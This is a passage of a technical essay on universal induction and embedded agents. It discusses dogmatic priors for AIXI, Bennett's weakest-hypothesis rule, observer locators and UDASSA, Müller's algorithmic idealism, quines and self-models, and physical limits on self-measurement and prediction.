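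$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Everything that had positive weight in $\xi$ still has positive weight in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the value of a policy is between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating from $\pi$ leads to zero reward forever, so deviating is worth at most about 0.01. If it expects $\pi$ to be worth 0.3, it will follow $\pi$.

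As long as AIXI avoids the forbidden action, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so the 99% never changes. The user of language B found out about the lamp because day 366 came regardless of what anyone believed, but AIXI would have to take the forbidden action to discover its mistake.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI then does worse than random guessing, unless it values only the next reward and so cannot be deterred by threats about the future. Another prior in the paper makes all policies equally good over a fixed lifetime, because each program for the prior's machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions.

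These results also affect the sense in which AIXI is the most intelligent agent. Legg–Hutter intelligence is an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. For some choices of the universal machine that defines this prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

One could try to exclude such machines as unnatural by requiring short interpreters in both directions between a candidate machine and a trusted one, but Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to the trusted machine. The requirement also might not exclude the dogmatic machine. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the trusted machine's programs. The interpreter for the other direction has to describe the trusted machine, $\varepsilon$ and $\pi$, and $\pi$ is easy to describe if it is "do nothing".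 In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a trusted machine by weighting all universal machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution this approach needs does not exist.

The other remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends additions such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible on any universal machine. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and some of them could destroy an embedded agent.

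### What the proofs use

Sterkenburg argues that brevity does not explain the successes of Solomonoff's method. The regret bound and the convergence results follow from universal dominance, which does not depend on length. Universal dominance means that, for each hypothesis, the mixture gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

A representation theorem supports the argument. In Solomonoff's mixture, a fair coin supplies the bits of programs. The theorem allows any computable source of random bits to replace that coin, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability. Suppose the new coin comes up 1 nine times out of ten. A program consisting of ten 1s then has weight $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, about 35 times the weight of the two-bit program 00, which is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the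 two coins produce exactly the same class of predictors. Each of these predictors can be described either as giving more weight to short programs or as giving more weight to programs with many 1s, and it is equally reliable under both descriptions.

The weights determine how quickly the mixture learns, since its regret is at most $-\log_2 w(i)$, but this only means that an agent quickly learns what it favoured from the start.

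Sunehag and Hutter defend the Solomonoff prior by deriving it from four demands on an agent's behaviour. The agent must use a program to make its predictions, and its choices must be consistent with one another. Its initial choice between programs may depend only on their length and on what is at stake. It must not change its chosen program after an observation that agrees with that program. The demand about length makes the prior depend on brevity, and therefore on the reference machine used to measure it.

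Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" that practical predictors could approximate, even though no computer can run it. Sterkenburg replies that any computable predictor is an approximation to Solomonoff's method on some universal machine, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable predictor.

A more promising defence is empirical. Deep neural networks can fit almost any function to their training data, and Louis, a physicist at Oxford, argues that they succeed on new data because of a built-in bias towards simple functions. In a study of yes-or-no functions by Mingard, Louis and colleagues, the probability that a network with random parameters produced a given function fell exponentially with the function's complexity, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but sees it as the discovery of one particular bias, which works for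 one kind of data. That seems right. People can learn from experience that a certain compressor suits the data they care about, but an agent needs a prior before it can learn anything from experience.

### Choosing the weakest hypothesis

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) attributes AIXI's dependence on a machine to its dualism. Bennett represents an agent's situation as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the agent's program, $f_2$ is the interpreter that runs it, and $f_3$ is the world, including the agent's body. The same program behaves differently on different interpreters, so performance depends on $f_2(f_1)$, not on $f_1$ alone. A claim that the program alone is optimal is subjective, because it holds only relative to an interpreter.

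In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) compares this split between software and hardware to Descartes's split between mind and matter. Bennett proposes treating the agent as part of its environment instead, so that there is no separate interpreter between the two.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) extends the objection to description length. In this framework a fact is a set of possible states of the world, and a hypothesis is a set of facts. If the language has a word for every fact, it also has a single word for any combination of facts, so every hypothesis can have length one. Hypotheses differ in length only when the vocabulary is limited.

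In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) proposes instead that an agent should choose the weakest hypothesis that fits its examples. The agent has a finite vocabulary of facts, and a statement is a set of these facts that can be true together. A statement's length is the number of facts in it, and its weakness is the number of statements that contain it. "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong because it rules out so much.

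The proof assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Suppose there are $N$ possible decisions outside the situations the agent has already seen, and a hypothesis permits $k$ of them. The set of correct decisions could be any subset of the $N$, which gives $2^N$ possibilities, and in $2^k$ of them the hypothesis permits every correct decision. Bennett therefore puts the hypothesis's probability of generalising at $2^k/2^N$. If $N$ is 10, a hypothesis that permits seven of the decisions has a probability of 1/8, and one that permits four has a probability of 1/64.

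This count does not penalize a hypothesis for permitting wrong decisions in new situations. Bennett's own definition of success is stricter: it requires the hypothesis to permit exactly the correct decisions. For a given set of situations, each hypothesis meets that standard for only one set of correct decisions. If every pairing of situations with correct decisions is equally likely, all the hypotheses that fit the known examples have the same chance of success, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. The advantage of weakness comes from the looser count.

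The experiment is better evidence, because it used the strict standard. Bennett tested binary addition and multiplication with four bits of input and four bits of output, so each operation had 16 correct strings. In each trial, a program received some of these strings as examples and found both the weakest and the shortest logical hypothesis that fitted them. It then used each hypothesis to fill in a missing bit in all 16 strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples and counted how often each kind of hypothesis recovered exactly the correct set.

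| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The difference for addition with six examples was well within the margin of error, but with 14 examples the weakest hypothesis did far better on both operations. The experiment covered only two small tasks in one logical language. It did not test Kolmogorov complexity, because Bennett holds that a direct comparison would bring back the interpreter the framework was meant to remove.

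Bennett also explains why short hypotheses often work. In a limited vocabulary, weak hypotheses may happen to have short forms, and natural selection would favour such vocabularies because they are efficient. Brevity would then correlate with successful generalisation without causing it.

Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, because adding words changes how many statements contain a given hypothesis. Bennett accepts that the rule is useless if the vocabulary cannot express the task, and that the search becomes intractable if it is too large. An embedded agent's vocabulary consists of its own sensors, memory and circuits, so it is less arbitrary than a universal machine that a theorist picks. But two agents with different sensors could still rank the same hypotheses differently.

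## Adding the observer to the description of the world

A physical theory could give the position of every particle at every moment and still not predict what a particular agent will see next. The agent's percepts are readings such as "this pixel is bright", and a list of particle positions contains nothing of that form. AIXI avoids this problem because its hypotheses are programs that output percepts directly. An embedded agent's hypotheses describe whole worlds, so each one also needs a rule that picks out the agent's percepts. The length of this rule counts toward the hypothesis's description length, so a short theory may be a worse hypothesis than a longer one if it needs a much longer rule.

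### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger calls such a rule a bridge hypothesis. The agent assigns it a probability, as it does for any other hypothesis, and revises that probability as percepts arrive.

Consider a robot whose camera has one pixel, which registers 1 for light and 0 for dark. The camera faces a lamp, and the robot's percepts so far are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Perhaps the lamp blinks, and the percept is 1 whenever light reaches the lens. Or perhaps the lamp is always on, but the camera has a fault and registers light only on odd-numbered steps. With made-up bit counts, the comparison might look like this:

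| Hypothesis | World | Bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinking lamp, working camera | 12 bits | 5 bits | 17 bits |
| Steady lamp, faulty camera | 8 bits | 9 bits | 17 bits |

Both hypotheses fit the percepts and have the same length, so the robot should consider them equally likely. It can tell them apart by fitting a second camera, which will register 1, 0, 1, 0 if the lamp blinks and 1, 1, 1, 1 if it doesn't. Even this test relies on the bridge hypothesis that the new camera works on every step. The answer matters if the robot's job is to keep the room lit, because it should replace the lamp if the lamp blinks and part of itself otherwise.

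An agent that applied no complexity penalty to bridges could believe that the world consists of a single pebble, with a bridge that assigns a different percept to each second of the pebble's existence. If it allowed only the simplest bridges, it would wrongly conclude that the world is made of bright and dark pixels.

Designers could avoid the trade-off by fixing the bridge in advance, but they don't know exactly how an agent's percepts arise from physics, and its hardware may change. With a fixed bridge, the robot could not consider that someone might have rewired its camera. An adjustable bridge can also represent a case that AIXI cannot, in which a fire destroys the robot and no later event counts as one of its percepts. Bensinger left open which bridges an agent should consider and how much weight each should get. The "bridge transform" of Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism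 is meant to fill this gap.

### Bits for the world and bits for the observer

Hutter had already proposed an exact way to charge for the observer, in the same 2010 paper that argues for Ockham's razor. A theory there consists of two programs. The program $q$ generates the whole history of a world, and the program $s$ reads that history and prints what one observer perceives. Given percepts $o_1 \ldots o_t$, the best theory is the pair with the smallest total length among those that reproduce the percepts exactly:

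$$\min_{q,\,s}\;\{\,\ell(q) + \ell(s) \;:\; U(s,\,U(q)) \text{ begins with } o_1 \ldots o_t\,\}$$

The program $s$ is the locator. It contains the observer's position and orientation and determines what the observer can perceive. Hutter's model observer is a video camera whose recording grows over time.

Hutter shows why the locator has to count by describing a world made by writing the binary numbers one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. This infinite string contains every finite string. If our universe has a finite digital record, the string contains that record, including everything anyone has ever seen. A very short program prints the string, so it would rank above every theory in physics if only the length of $q$ counted.

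Suppose, for illustration, that this program takes 50 bits, a rival theory takes 2,000 bits for its physics and 300 for its locator, and the observer has recorded 10,000 bits.

| Theory | World | Locator | Total | Total after 20,000 recorded bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings | 50 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,050 bits | 20,050 bits |
| Physics | 2,000 bits | 300 bits | 2,300 bits | 2,300 bits |

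The all-strings locator is long because the string contains all $2^{10{,}000}$ possible 10,000-bit records, so picking out the right one takes about as many bits as writing it down. The all-strings theory also can't predict the next percept, because the observer's record is followed by a 0 in some places and a 1 in others. Each new percept therefore adds a bit to the locator. The physics needs no additions as long as its predictions are right. After 10,000 recorded bits it is 7,750 bits shorter, and under a prior that halves with each additional bit of description length, the odds in its favour are $2^{7{,}750}$ to 1.

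Real physics involves chance. When a theory gives only probabilities, Hutter adds to the total $-\log_2$ of the probability the theory gave to the actual percepts. If 3,000 of the 10,000 recorded bits came from events as unpredictable as fair coin tosses, the total for physics would be 5,300 bits, still far below 10,050.

Hutter also estimates how many bits it takes to locate a person in our universe. Perhaps $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so giving the Sun's number in a list of stars ordered by age takes 75 bits. Choosing the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and choosing one person from 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. By comparison, Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, though the shortest version might be a tenth of that. The same kind of comparison explains why it made sense for astronomers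 to stop placing the Earth at the center. Their theory of the planets became simpler by more bits than they needed to specify where the Earth was and work out what people see from it.

However, the 111 bits don't include the code for recognising a star in a mass of particles, which a program needs before it can number the stars. They also exclude the code for identifying which signals in a person's nerves are the percepts. Hutter suggests using coordinates in space and time instead of numbered lists, but coordinates don't identify the signals either. The missing code could be much longer than 111 bits, but its length doesn't grow with the number of percepts, so with enough percepts a good physical theory will still give a shorter total description than its rivals.

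A harder problem is that the total length hardly constrains how the bits are divided between world and locator. Hutter considers a program that runs all programs side by side and so generates every computable universe. To find an observer in it, the locator has to specify a universe, which it can do by containing the program for our physics. This moves the physics from $q$ to $s$ and increases the total only by a constant. A locator could even ignore the world and compute the percepts itself. An agent that only wants to predict its percepts can ignore how the bits are divided, because all these pairs predict the same percepts. If it wants to know what exists besides its percepts, the answer depends on small constants that vary with the reference machine.

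### Weighing moments of experience

Hutter's rule selects one theory for an observer's whole history. A related proposal, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), gives a weight to each moment of experience. Wei Dai had the idea, and Finney (2005) set it out in *UD + ASSA*, written for a mailing list about theories in which everything possible exists. Paul Christiano took it up in a 2011 post listed on LessWrong's *UDASSA* page.

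Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines an observer-moment as a stretch of experience too short to contain any perceptible change. Each observer-moment, encoded as a string of bits, gets its weight from the universal distribution, a Solomonoff-style mixture of all programs. Finney then treats your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with these weights. He strongly suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs that first build a universe and then select the observer. In the example above, such a program has 2,300 bits and contributes $2^{-2{,}300}$ to the observer's weight. Finney's suspicion is a guess about what short programs look like. If the shortest ones combined the two steps, nobody could compare observers by comparing their locators.

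One attraction of UDASSA is that it can handle an infinite universe with infinitely many copies of you. The copies cannot all have the same positive probability, because the sum would be infinite. Under UDASSA, copies in remote places have less weight because their locators are longer. Place number 1,000 takes about 10 bits to state and place number $10^{100}$ takes about 332, plus a few bits to mark where the number ends. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the locators add up to at most one, however large the universe is.

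The weights of exact copies add up, so two copies that each need a 300-bit locator have the same total weight as one copy with a 299-bit locator. Christiano applies this to a mind running on a computer two atoms thick, which could be sliced into two working computers, each one atom thick. The thick computer already has twice the weight of a thin one, because a locator can point to either layer, so slicing it doesn't change the total weight. This approach avoids having to say when during the slicing a second mind appears, but it also means the thickness of a computer affects how much its simulations count.

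Dai later abandoned the theory. One of the 2007 messages reprinted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* describes a game in which a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will support your family if you correctly guess whether a ten-sided die has landed on 0. If it has, the scientist makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. Across the ten possible outcomes, 91 copies of you should guess "yes" and 9 should guess "no", so by counting observer-moments you should be 91% sure of a 0. Dai would still answer "no", because that supports the family in nine outcomes out of ten.

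A reader's comment under Dai's post disputes the 91%. It argues that specifying which copy you are takes about 6.5 extra bits, which cancels the effect of the number of copies and brings the probability back to 10%. The cancellation depends on how the locator works. If it follows you to the moment of copying and then picks a duplicate, the copies share your original weight. If it specifies each computer's coordinates directly, every copy has a full weight of its own. Programs of both kinds contribute to the universal distribution, and the shorter kind dominates, so the theory does not firmly predict that the number of copies affects the probability.

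Dai's main point holds either way. The family receives the money once per outcome, not once per copy, so you can decide without knowing how likely you are to be any particular copy. This shows that 91% would be the wrong number to bet with, but not that it would be the wrong degree of belief. Dai concluded that an agent should weigh the outcomes it cares about, and that these weights can be subjective.

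### Observers who are easy to point to

UDASSA also depends on the choice of reference machine, and Dai could not imagine what would justify choosing one machine over the others. Defenders can appeal to a version of the regret bound. According to LessWrong's page, UDASSA's probabilities can be lower than any rival sampling rule's by at most a factor that depends on the rival's complexity. This bound protects an agent that keeps receiving evidence, such as the user of the badly chosen language in the lamp example. But two exact copies have the same percepts by definition, so if a language gives one a one-bit locator and the other a 300-bit locator, nothing they have perceived can correct the imbalance.

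Even in a sensible language, UDASSA favours observers near landmarks. Picking out a typical person from 7 billion takes 33 bits, but if the phrase "the oldest person" takes only 10, the oldest person has $2^{23}$, or about 8 million, times the weight of a typical one. UDASSA then implies that, before you look at any evidence about your age, you have roughly a one in a thousand chance of being the oldest person alive, which seems absurdly high. Some unevenness is inevitable in an infinite universe, but 7 billion people could be given equal weight. In AI design, the same bias can favour hypotheses whose inhabitants put their outputs where a short program will find them.

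Finney's summary also concedes that if you are more likely to be something with a short description, you might be a table or the number 3. Finney replies that we should compare ourselves only with things of a similar nature and complexity. This requires deciding what counts as similar. Hutter avoids that decision by sampling from all locations, "living or dead", and using the observer's own record to narrow them down.

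The last problem, the grain of truth, is that the universal distribution covers only what a computer can generate. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, credits Dai with the example of a device that solves the halting problem. UDASSA gives such a device probability zero, so nobody should adopt the theory unless they are certain the device is impossible. Dai feared that programmers would build UDASSA into an AI, which could then never accept that anything uncomputable exists, whatever it observed.

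### Starting from the observer

Unlike Hutter, who starts with a world and adds an observer, the physicist Markus Müller of the Austrian Academy of Sciences starts with the observer's state. In *Law without law* (2018), he tries to derive the appearance of a world from that state without assuming that a world exists.

Müller's *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) presents the current version, which rests on two postulates. The first is that there is a set of "self states", the patterns that one can be at a given moment, and that your present self state determines everything there is to say about you, including what can be inferred about your past and future. The second is that you will move from your present state to another at random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign. Induction is therefore the law of nature in this theory, whereas most theories treat it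 as a way to guess what will happen under the laws of nature.

Müller has proved theorems about one simple case, the bit model, in which a self state is a finite string $x$ of 0s and 1s that gains one bit at each step. The probability that this bit is $b$ is Solomonoff's prediction $\mathbf{M}(b \mid x)$, rescaled so that the two probabilities add up to one.

An apparent world emerges from this because of a result that Müller calls inverse Solomonoff induction. Let $\mu$ be any computable process that generates bits, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of its shortest program. With probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the chances that govern the observer will converge to those of $\mu$. We can see why by treating $\mathbf{M}$ as a mixture of hypotheses. Drawing bits from a mixture is equivalent to drawing one hypothesis at random, according to the weights, and letting it generate all the bits.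 The draw picks $\mu$ with probability about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. When it does, Solomonoff's ordinary convergence theorem implies that the predictions of $\mathbf{M}$ approach those of $\mu$.

From then on, the observer's experience unfolds as if the program for $\mu$ were running and the observer were part of it. The program may compute much more than the observer's bits, and everything it computes together serves as an external world with probabilistic laws. A process with a 20-bit program has a chance of at least about one in a million of emerging, whereas for a 100-bit program the guaranteed minimum is only about one in $10^{30}$. Müller notes that the observer's place in the world must also be simple, because the program for $\mu$ must specify both. Here, Hutter's sum of world and locator follows from the postulates. The percepts need not be simple, since even a very short program for tossing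 a coin produces records that do not compress.

Other people require a separate argument, since each observer starts out with a private world. Müller imagines a guinea pig, Abby, who can observe the brain states of another guinea pig, Bambi. The physics of Abby's world gives probabilities for what Bambi's brain will do next, and the second postulate gives probabilities for what Bambi will experience. Müller proves that, under some natural assumptions, the two converge as Bambi's state accumulates data, so Abby and Bambi share a world in the long run. Before then, the probabilities can differ, and Bambi's body might do things in Abby's world that are very unlikely for Bambi to experience. Müller first called this a "probabilistic zombie" and now calls it a "probabilistic changeling".

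### Boltzmann brains

Changelings are central to Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains. In a large enough universe, random fluctuations will occasionally assemble matter into a working brain with a full set of false memories. Some cosmological models predict far more of these brains than ordinary ones, perhaps $10^{100}$ times as many. If you should expect to be a typical member of all the brains in your present state, you should expect to be a Boltzmann brain, and therefore to fall apart shortly or to see hot radiation instead of the night sky.

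UDASSA offers a partial answer. Most Boltzmann brains appear so late that specifying the date would take an astronomical number of bits. But a locator could instead find an ordinary brain and then search for the next identical pattern after the stars have burned out, which might take only a few dozen more bits. The Boltzmann brain would then have a small but not negligible share of the weight.

For Müller, the question of which brain you are has no answer, because you are a self state that both the ordinary brain and the Boltzmann brain embody. What you experience next depends only on that state, and a good method of induction will extrapolate the regularities in your memories, so you should expect another normal moment on Earth, however many Boltzmann brains there are. The Boltzmann brain's next state will be very improbable according to your own chances, which makes that brain the changeling.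 By the same reasoning, Müller argues that you shouldn't expect signs that you are in a computer simulation just because simulated minds are numerous, and that switching off a simulation does not in general end the experience of those inside it.

### Disputes over Müller's theory

The most obvious objection, which Müller himself raises, is that nobody else can check predictions like these. If a computer simulates a dying patient's brain, the simulation will report that it has woken up, whether or not the patient has. A physicalist would add that once we know what happens to the body and the computer, there is no further fact to predict. Müller replies that the same theory also makes public predictions, for example that we will find simple probabilistic laws, and that the success of these public predictions is evidence for the private ones.

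The evidence for the theory seems weak. Müller's theorems imply that in ordinary conditions its probabilities converge to those of standard physics, so most experiments could not distinguish the two. The theory also predicts simple, probabilistic laws, but physicists knew the laws were like this long before the theory existed. A more specific successful prediction would be stronger evidence, and Müller has preliminary results suggesting that observers should typically find some of the strange correlations of quantum theory.

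The choice of reference machine is a problem here too. Müller counts a claim as a prediction of the bit model only if it holds for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrary choice, but different machines can still assign different values to any fixed string, so the secure results concern only the long run. They don't settle what someone worried about being a Boltzmann brain should expect in the next few seconds.

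Müller's observers also never choose anything. They pass from state to state by chance, and Müller points out that no established physical theory has free choice in its equations either. That is a fair reply for a theory of physics, but the theory still gives an agent no way to compare its possible actions.

Müller regards the bit model as provisional because of what he calls the erasure problem. A self state in this model only gains bits, so it contains a complete record of its earlier states. But people forget, and any machine with a finite memory must eventually overwrite something. Müller is looking for a version that allows forgetting and still yields an external world. He expects that an observer who lost enough memory there could "fall out of the world" and later find itself in another.

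## Fitting a self-model inside the agent

Because a complete model of the world would have to include the agent and the model itself, MIRI concludes that "An agent can't fit inside its own head."

The claim that an agent cannot contain a complete self-model could mean that it cannot store a complete description of itself, that it cannot compute everything that follows from such a description, or that it cannot measure its own complete physical state. According to *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016), any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself. But such a system has no general method for predicting everything it will do, and it cannot inspect itself without disturbing what it inspects.

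### A program that prints itself

Self-description seems impossible because a program that prints a text normally contains both the text and the code to print it. In Python, `print('hello')` is 14 characters long but prints only five. A program that printed those 14 characters in the same way would be longer still, so repeated quoting never produces a program that prints its own source code.

The solution is to store a text once and use it twice. This works even in English:

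> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction again. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, a name Douglas Hofstadter chose in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

To build one in Python, we begin with a template that has a blank in it: `c = %r; print(c %% c)`. Python fills the blank, `%r`, with any text we supply and puts quotation marks around it. It also turns the double `%%` into a single `%`. Next we store the template under the name `c`. Finally we print the template with the template itself in the blank, which is what `print(c % c)` does. The complete program is:

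```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The program outputs exactly this line. It has 41 characters and its template has 21, so the stored text is about half the size of the program it describes. This is possible because the program is repetitive and can therefore be compressed.

*Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) explains how a machine can print its own description, using a machine made of two parts, Alice and Bob. Alice only prints a description of Bob. Bob takes any description, works out which machine would print it, and prints that machine's description together with the one he received. When Bob receives his own description, the machine that would print it is Alice, so he prints a description of the whole machine. This avoids an infinite regress because Bob can derive Alice's description from what she printed, so nothing has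 to store it.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, extends this from printing to any computation. Take any program that receives the text of a program as one of its inputs. There is then another program that does the same thing with its own text as that input. In symbols, for every computable function $f$ there is a program $e$ whose output on any input $y$ is:

$$\varphi_e(y) = f(e, y)$$

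If $f$ returns its first input, $e$ is a quine. If $f$ counts the characters in its first input, $e$ prints its own length. A programmer can therefore begin any program with "let $s$ be my own source code" and implement that line. The simplest method adds a copy of the code as data, which roughly doubles the program's length.

So an agent can store a complete description of its own program. Svozil adds that this doesn't mean the agent can obtain one, because no general method can infer a system's rules from its behaviour. A quine works because someone who knew its code wrote the description into it. That description covers only the program, not the hardware that runs it.

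### Counting states

An agent must also model the rest of the world, and here size does impose a limit. If a world has 100 bits, with 40 in the agent's memory and 60 outside it, the memory has $2^{40}$ possible states and the surroundings have $2^{60}$. Whatever code the agent uses, each memory state must correspond to an average of $2^{20}$, or about a million, outside states. The agent therefore cannot distinguish all the worlds it might be in, however it gets its information. For the same reason, no lossless compression program can shorten every file.

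But the agent does not need a separate memory state for every possible world to describe the actual one. Suppose the 60 outside bits are 01 repeated thirty times. We cut a hole in the world where the agent's memory goes, then compress the rest along with the hole's location. If the result fits into 40 bits, we write it into the hole and fill the leftover space with zeros. The memory now determines all 100 bits, because decompressing it gives the 60 bits outside and copying the memory itself into the hole gives the other 40. The decompression program also takes up space, so a real agent would need far more than 40 bits, but the construction would be the same.

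At most $2^{40}$ of the $2^{60}$ outside patterns, fewer than one in a million, can have a description this short. Whether an agent can hold an exact model of its world therefore depends on how compressible the world is. The laws of our universe may well be short enough, if Hutter's guess of 160,000 bits is even roughly right. Chance outcomes do not compress, however, so an agent in a world with chance might store the laws but not the whole history.

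MIRI concedes that an agent smaller than its world might contain the right model of it. The agent could know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very approximately. So the claim that an accurate world model can't fit in the agent's head is correct for a model that spells out every detail, but not for one that generates details as needed.

A self-model can also save space by using a short program that behaves the same way as the agent's long one. With the short program in its model of the world, the agent can still predict its own outputs correctly, but it would get other things wrong. In Soares's game with the thermometer, the outcome depends on the heat the agent gives off, and two programs with the same outputs can produce different amounts of heat.

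### A model that the agent expands on demand

John Wentworth's *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* shows how a machine could reason about itself with a model of this kind. The idea comes from lazy evaluation in programming. A computer can store the infinite list of even numbers as the rule "start at 0 and keep adding 2" and calculate the thousandth entry only when someone asks for it.

Wentworth's machine is a Turing machine, which has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. At every step it also receives a few input bits and a few random bits, and sends out a few output bits. Write $h_t$ for the state and position of the head at step $t$, $T_t$ for the contents of the tape, and $i_t$, $r_t$ and $o_t$ for the input, random and output bits. In outline, the probability of a whole history is a product of simple local rules:

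$$P(h_0, T_0)\prod_{t \ge 1} P(i_t, r_t \mid \text{past})\;P(h_t \mid h_{t-1}, T_{t-1}, i_t, r_t)\;P(T_t \mid T_{t-1}, h_{t-1})\;P(o_t \mid h_t)$$

The first factor inside the product comes from a model of the rest of the world, in which later inputs can depend on earlier outputs. The other factors are the machine's own rules. These cover an infinite history but are finite in number, so a programmer can write them onto the tape before the machine starts. The rules include a description of the starting tape, which itself contains the rules, and the programmer uses a quine to handle this circularity. The machine can then calculate probabilities about itself in the same way as about anything else.

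Any question about one particular variable has an answer. For example, "What will the output be at step 500?" has an answer because the machine outputs something at every step. But the machine may not find the answer in time. If it simulates itself and needs ten steps for each simulated step, it will learn its output at step 500 only when it reaches step 5,000. It must output a fixed number of bits at every step, so it cannot pause the world while it computes. To know in time, it needs a shortcut, such as a proof that at step 500 it will still be computing and sending the default output it uses when it has no result.

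Other questions have no answer. Suppose the machine outputs 00 until it finishes a computation, and then 10 to mean "zero" or 11 to mean "one". A programmer tells it to calculate which value its first output other than 00 is least likely to have, and then to output that value. The computation might never finish, in which case there is no first output other than 00 and the question is about a variable that does not exist. Even an outside observer with unlimited computing power could not answer it. The question is defective even though the description of the machine is sound.

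Wentworth also points out that the machine can behave consistently by outputting zero or one with probability 1/2 each. Neither value is then less likely than the other, so both are acceptable. Ordinary probabilistic reasoning would not find this solution, and predictors that can find such solutions need special machinery.

Wentworth, then, sees the main problem as enlarging the set of questions the agent can answer, rather than representing the agent. An agent certainly needs to update on evidence, which it could do lazily by storing its raw inputs and consulting them when they become relevant. It also needs to identify good actions correctly before it has to act. Its other needs depend on one's decision theory, which Wentworth leaves open.

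The construction gives the machine exact knowledge of its own rules and starting state. A real agent would not have this knowledge, and would have to observe itself to correct its self-model. It could do without exact knowledge by treating itself as a black box and modelling only its inputs and outputs, but then it could learn nothing from a scan of its own circuits.

### Measuring one's own state

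Breuer (1995) proves in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system's evolution involves chance.

The 100-bit world shows why this is to be expected. Two states of that world can match on all 40 bits of the agent's memory and differ in the other 60. The agent's records are the same in both, so it cannot tell at that moment which state it is in. This assumes only that the agent is part of the system and that the rest of the system can vary while the agent's records stay the same. An agent that measures only itself has the same problem if it stores the result in one part of its memory.

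Breuer's theorem limits what an agent can measure, not what it can store. The agent with the compressed world in its memory has a correct description of all 100 bits, but it would have the same description if one of the outside bits were different. The description is correct because someone wrote it into the agent's memory correctly, and the agent cannot confirm the whole description by observation. The theorem also concerns present states, so it leaves open how much an agent could record about its own earlier state.

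Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Aerts calls an observation of a property perfect only if it gives the right answer whatever state the observed system is in. An observer with complete knowledge of its own state would have to know whether its observations are perfect, and from this Aerts derives a contradiction resembling the liar paradox. A second observer could check the first, but could not check itself in the same way. Aerts accepts that real observers can be right with high probability about many properties, so the result rules out certainty but still allows useful self-observation.

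Svozil adds a physical obstacle, since an agent can't measure something without interacting with it and so disturbing it. In classical physics the agent could make this disturbance as small as it liked, just as a very light pendulum hardly affects a very heavy one coupled to it. In quantum physics, every interaction exchanges at least one quantum of action, a fixed minimum amount, so some disturbance always remains.

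### Predictors inside the universe they predict

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derives limits on prediction that hold under any laws of physics and for any amount of computing power. These limits depend on the assumption that the predictor is part of the universe it predicts.

Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on $U$. The setup $X(u)$ covers how someone has configured the device in history $u$, including the question and any data or program. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is the device's answer, yes or no. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?":

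$$\text{whenever } X(u) = x: \qquad Y(u) = \text{yes} \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

A device that infers tomorrow's weather needs one setup in which it always answers "Will it rain?" correctly and another in which it always answers "Will it stay dry?" correctly.

No device can infer its own conclusion, because it would have to answer correctly whether that conclusion is "no". To do this, it would have to conclude "yes" exactly when it concludes "no", which is impossible.

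Wolpert also gives a physical version, in which a computer in a deterministic, classical universe displays "yes" or "no" at noon. Each state of the universe in which the display shows "yes" leads, by the laws of physics, to a particular state at one o'clock. The computer is asked whether the universe at one o'clock will be outside the set of these later states. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, so the display is wrong either way. More time would not help, and neither would loading the correct answer into the computer beforehand, so the obstacle is not a lack of storage. The limit applies to what a device can reliably compute and, since the definition does not mention the order of events, to what it can observe or remember.

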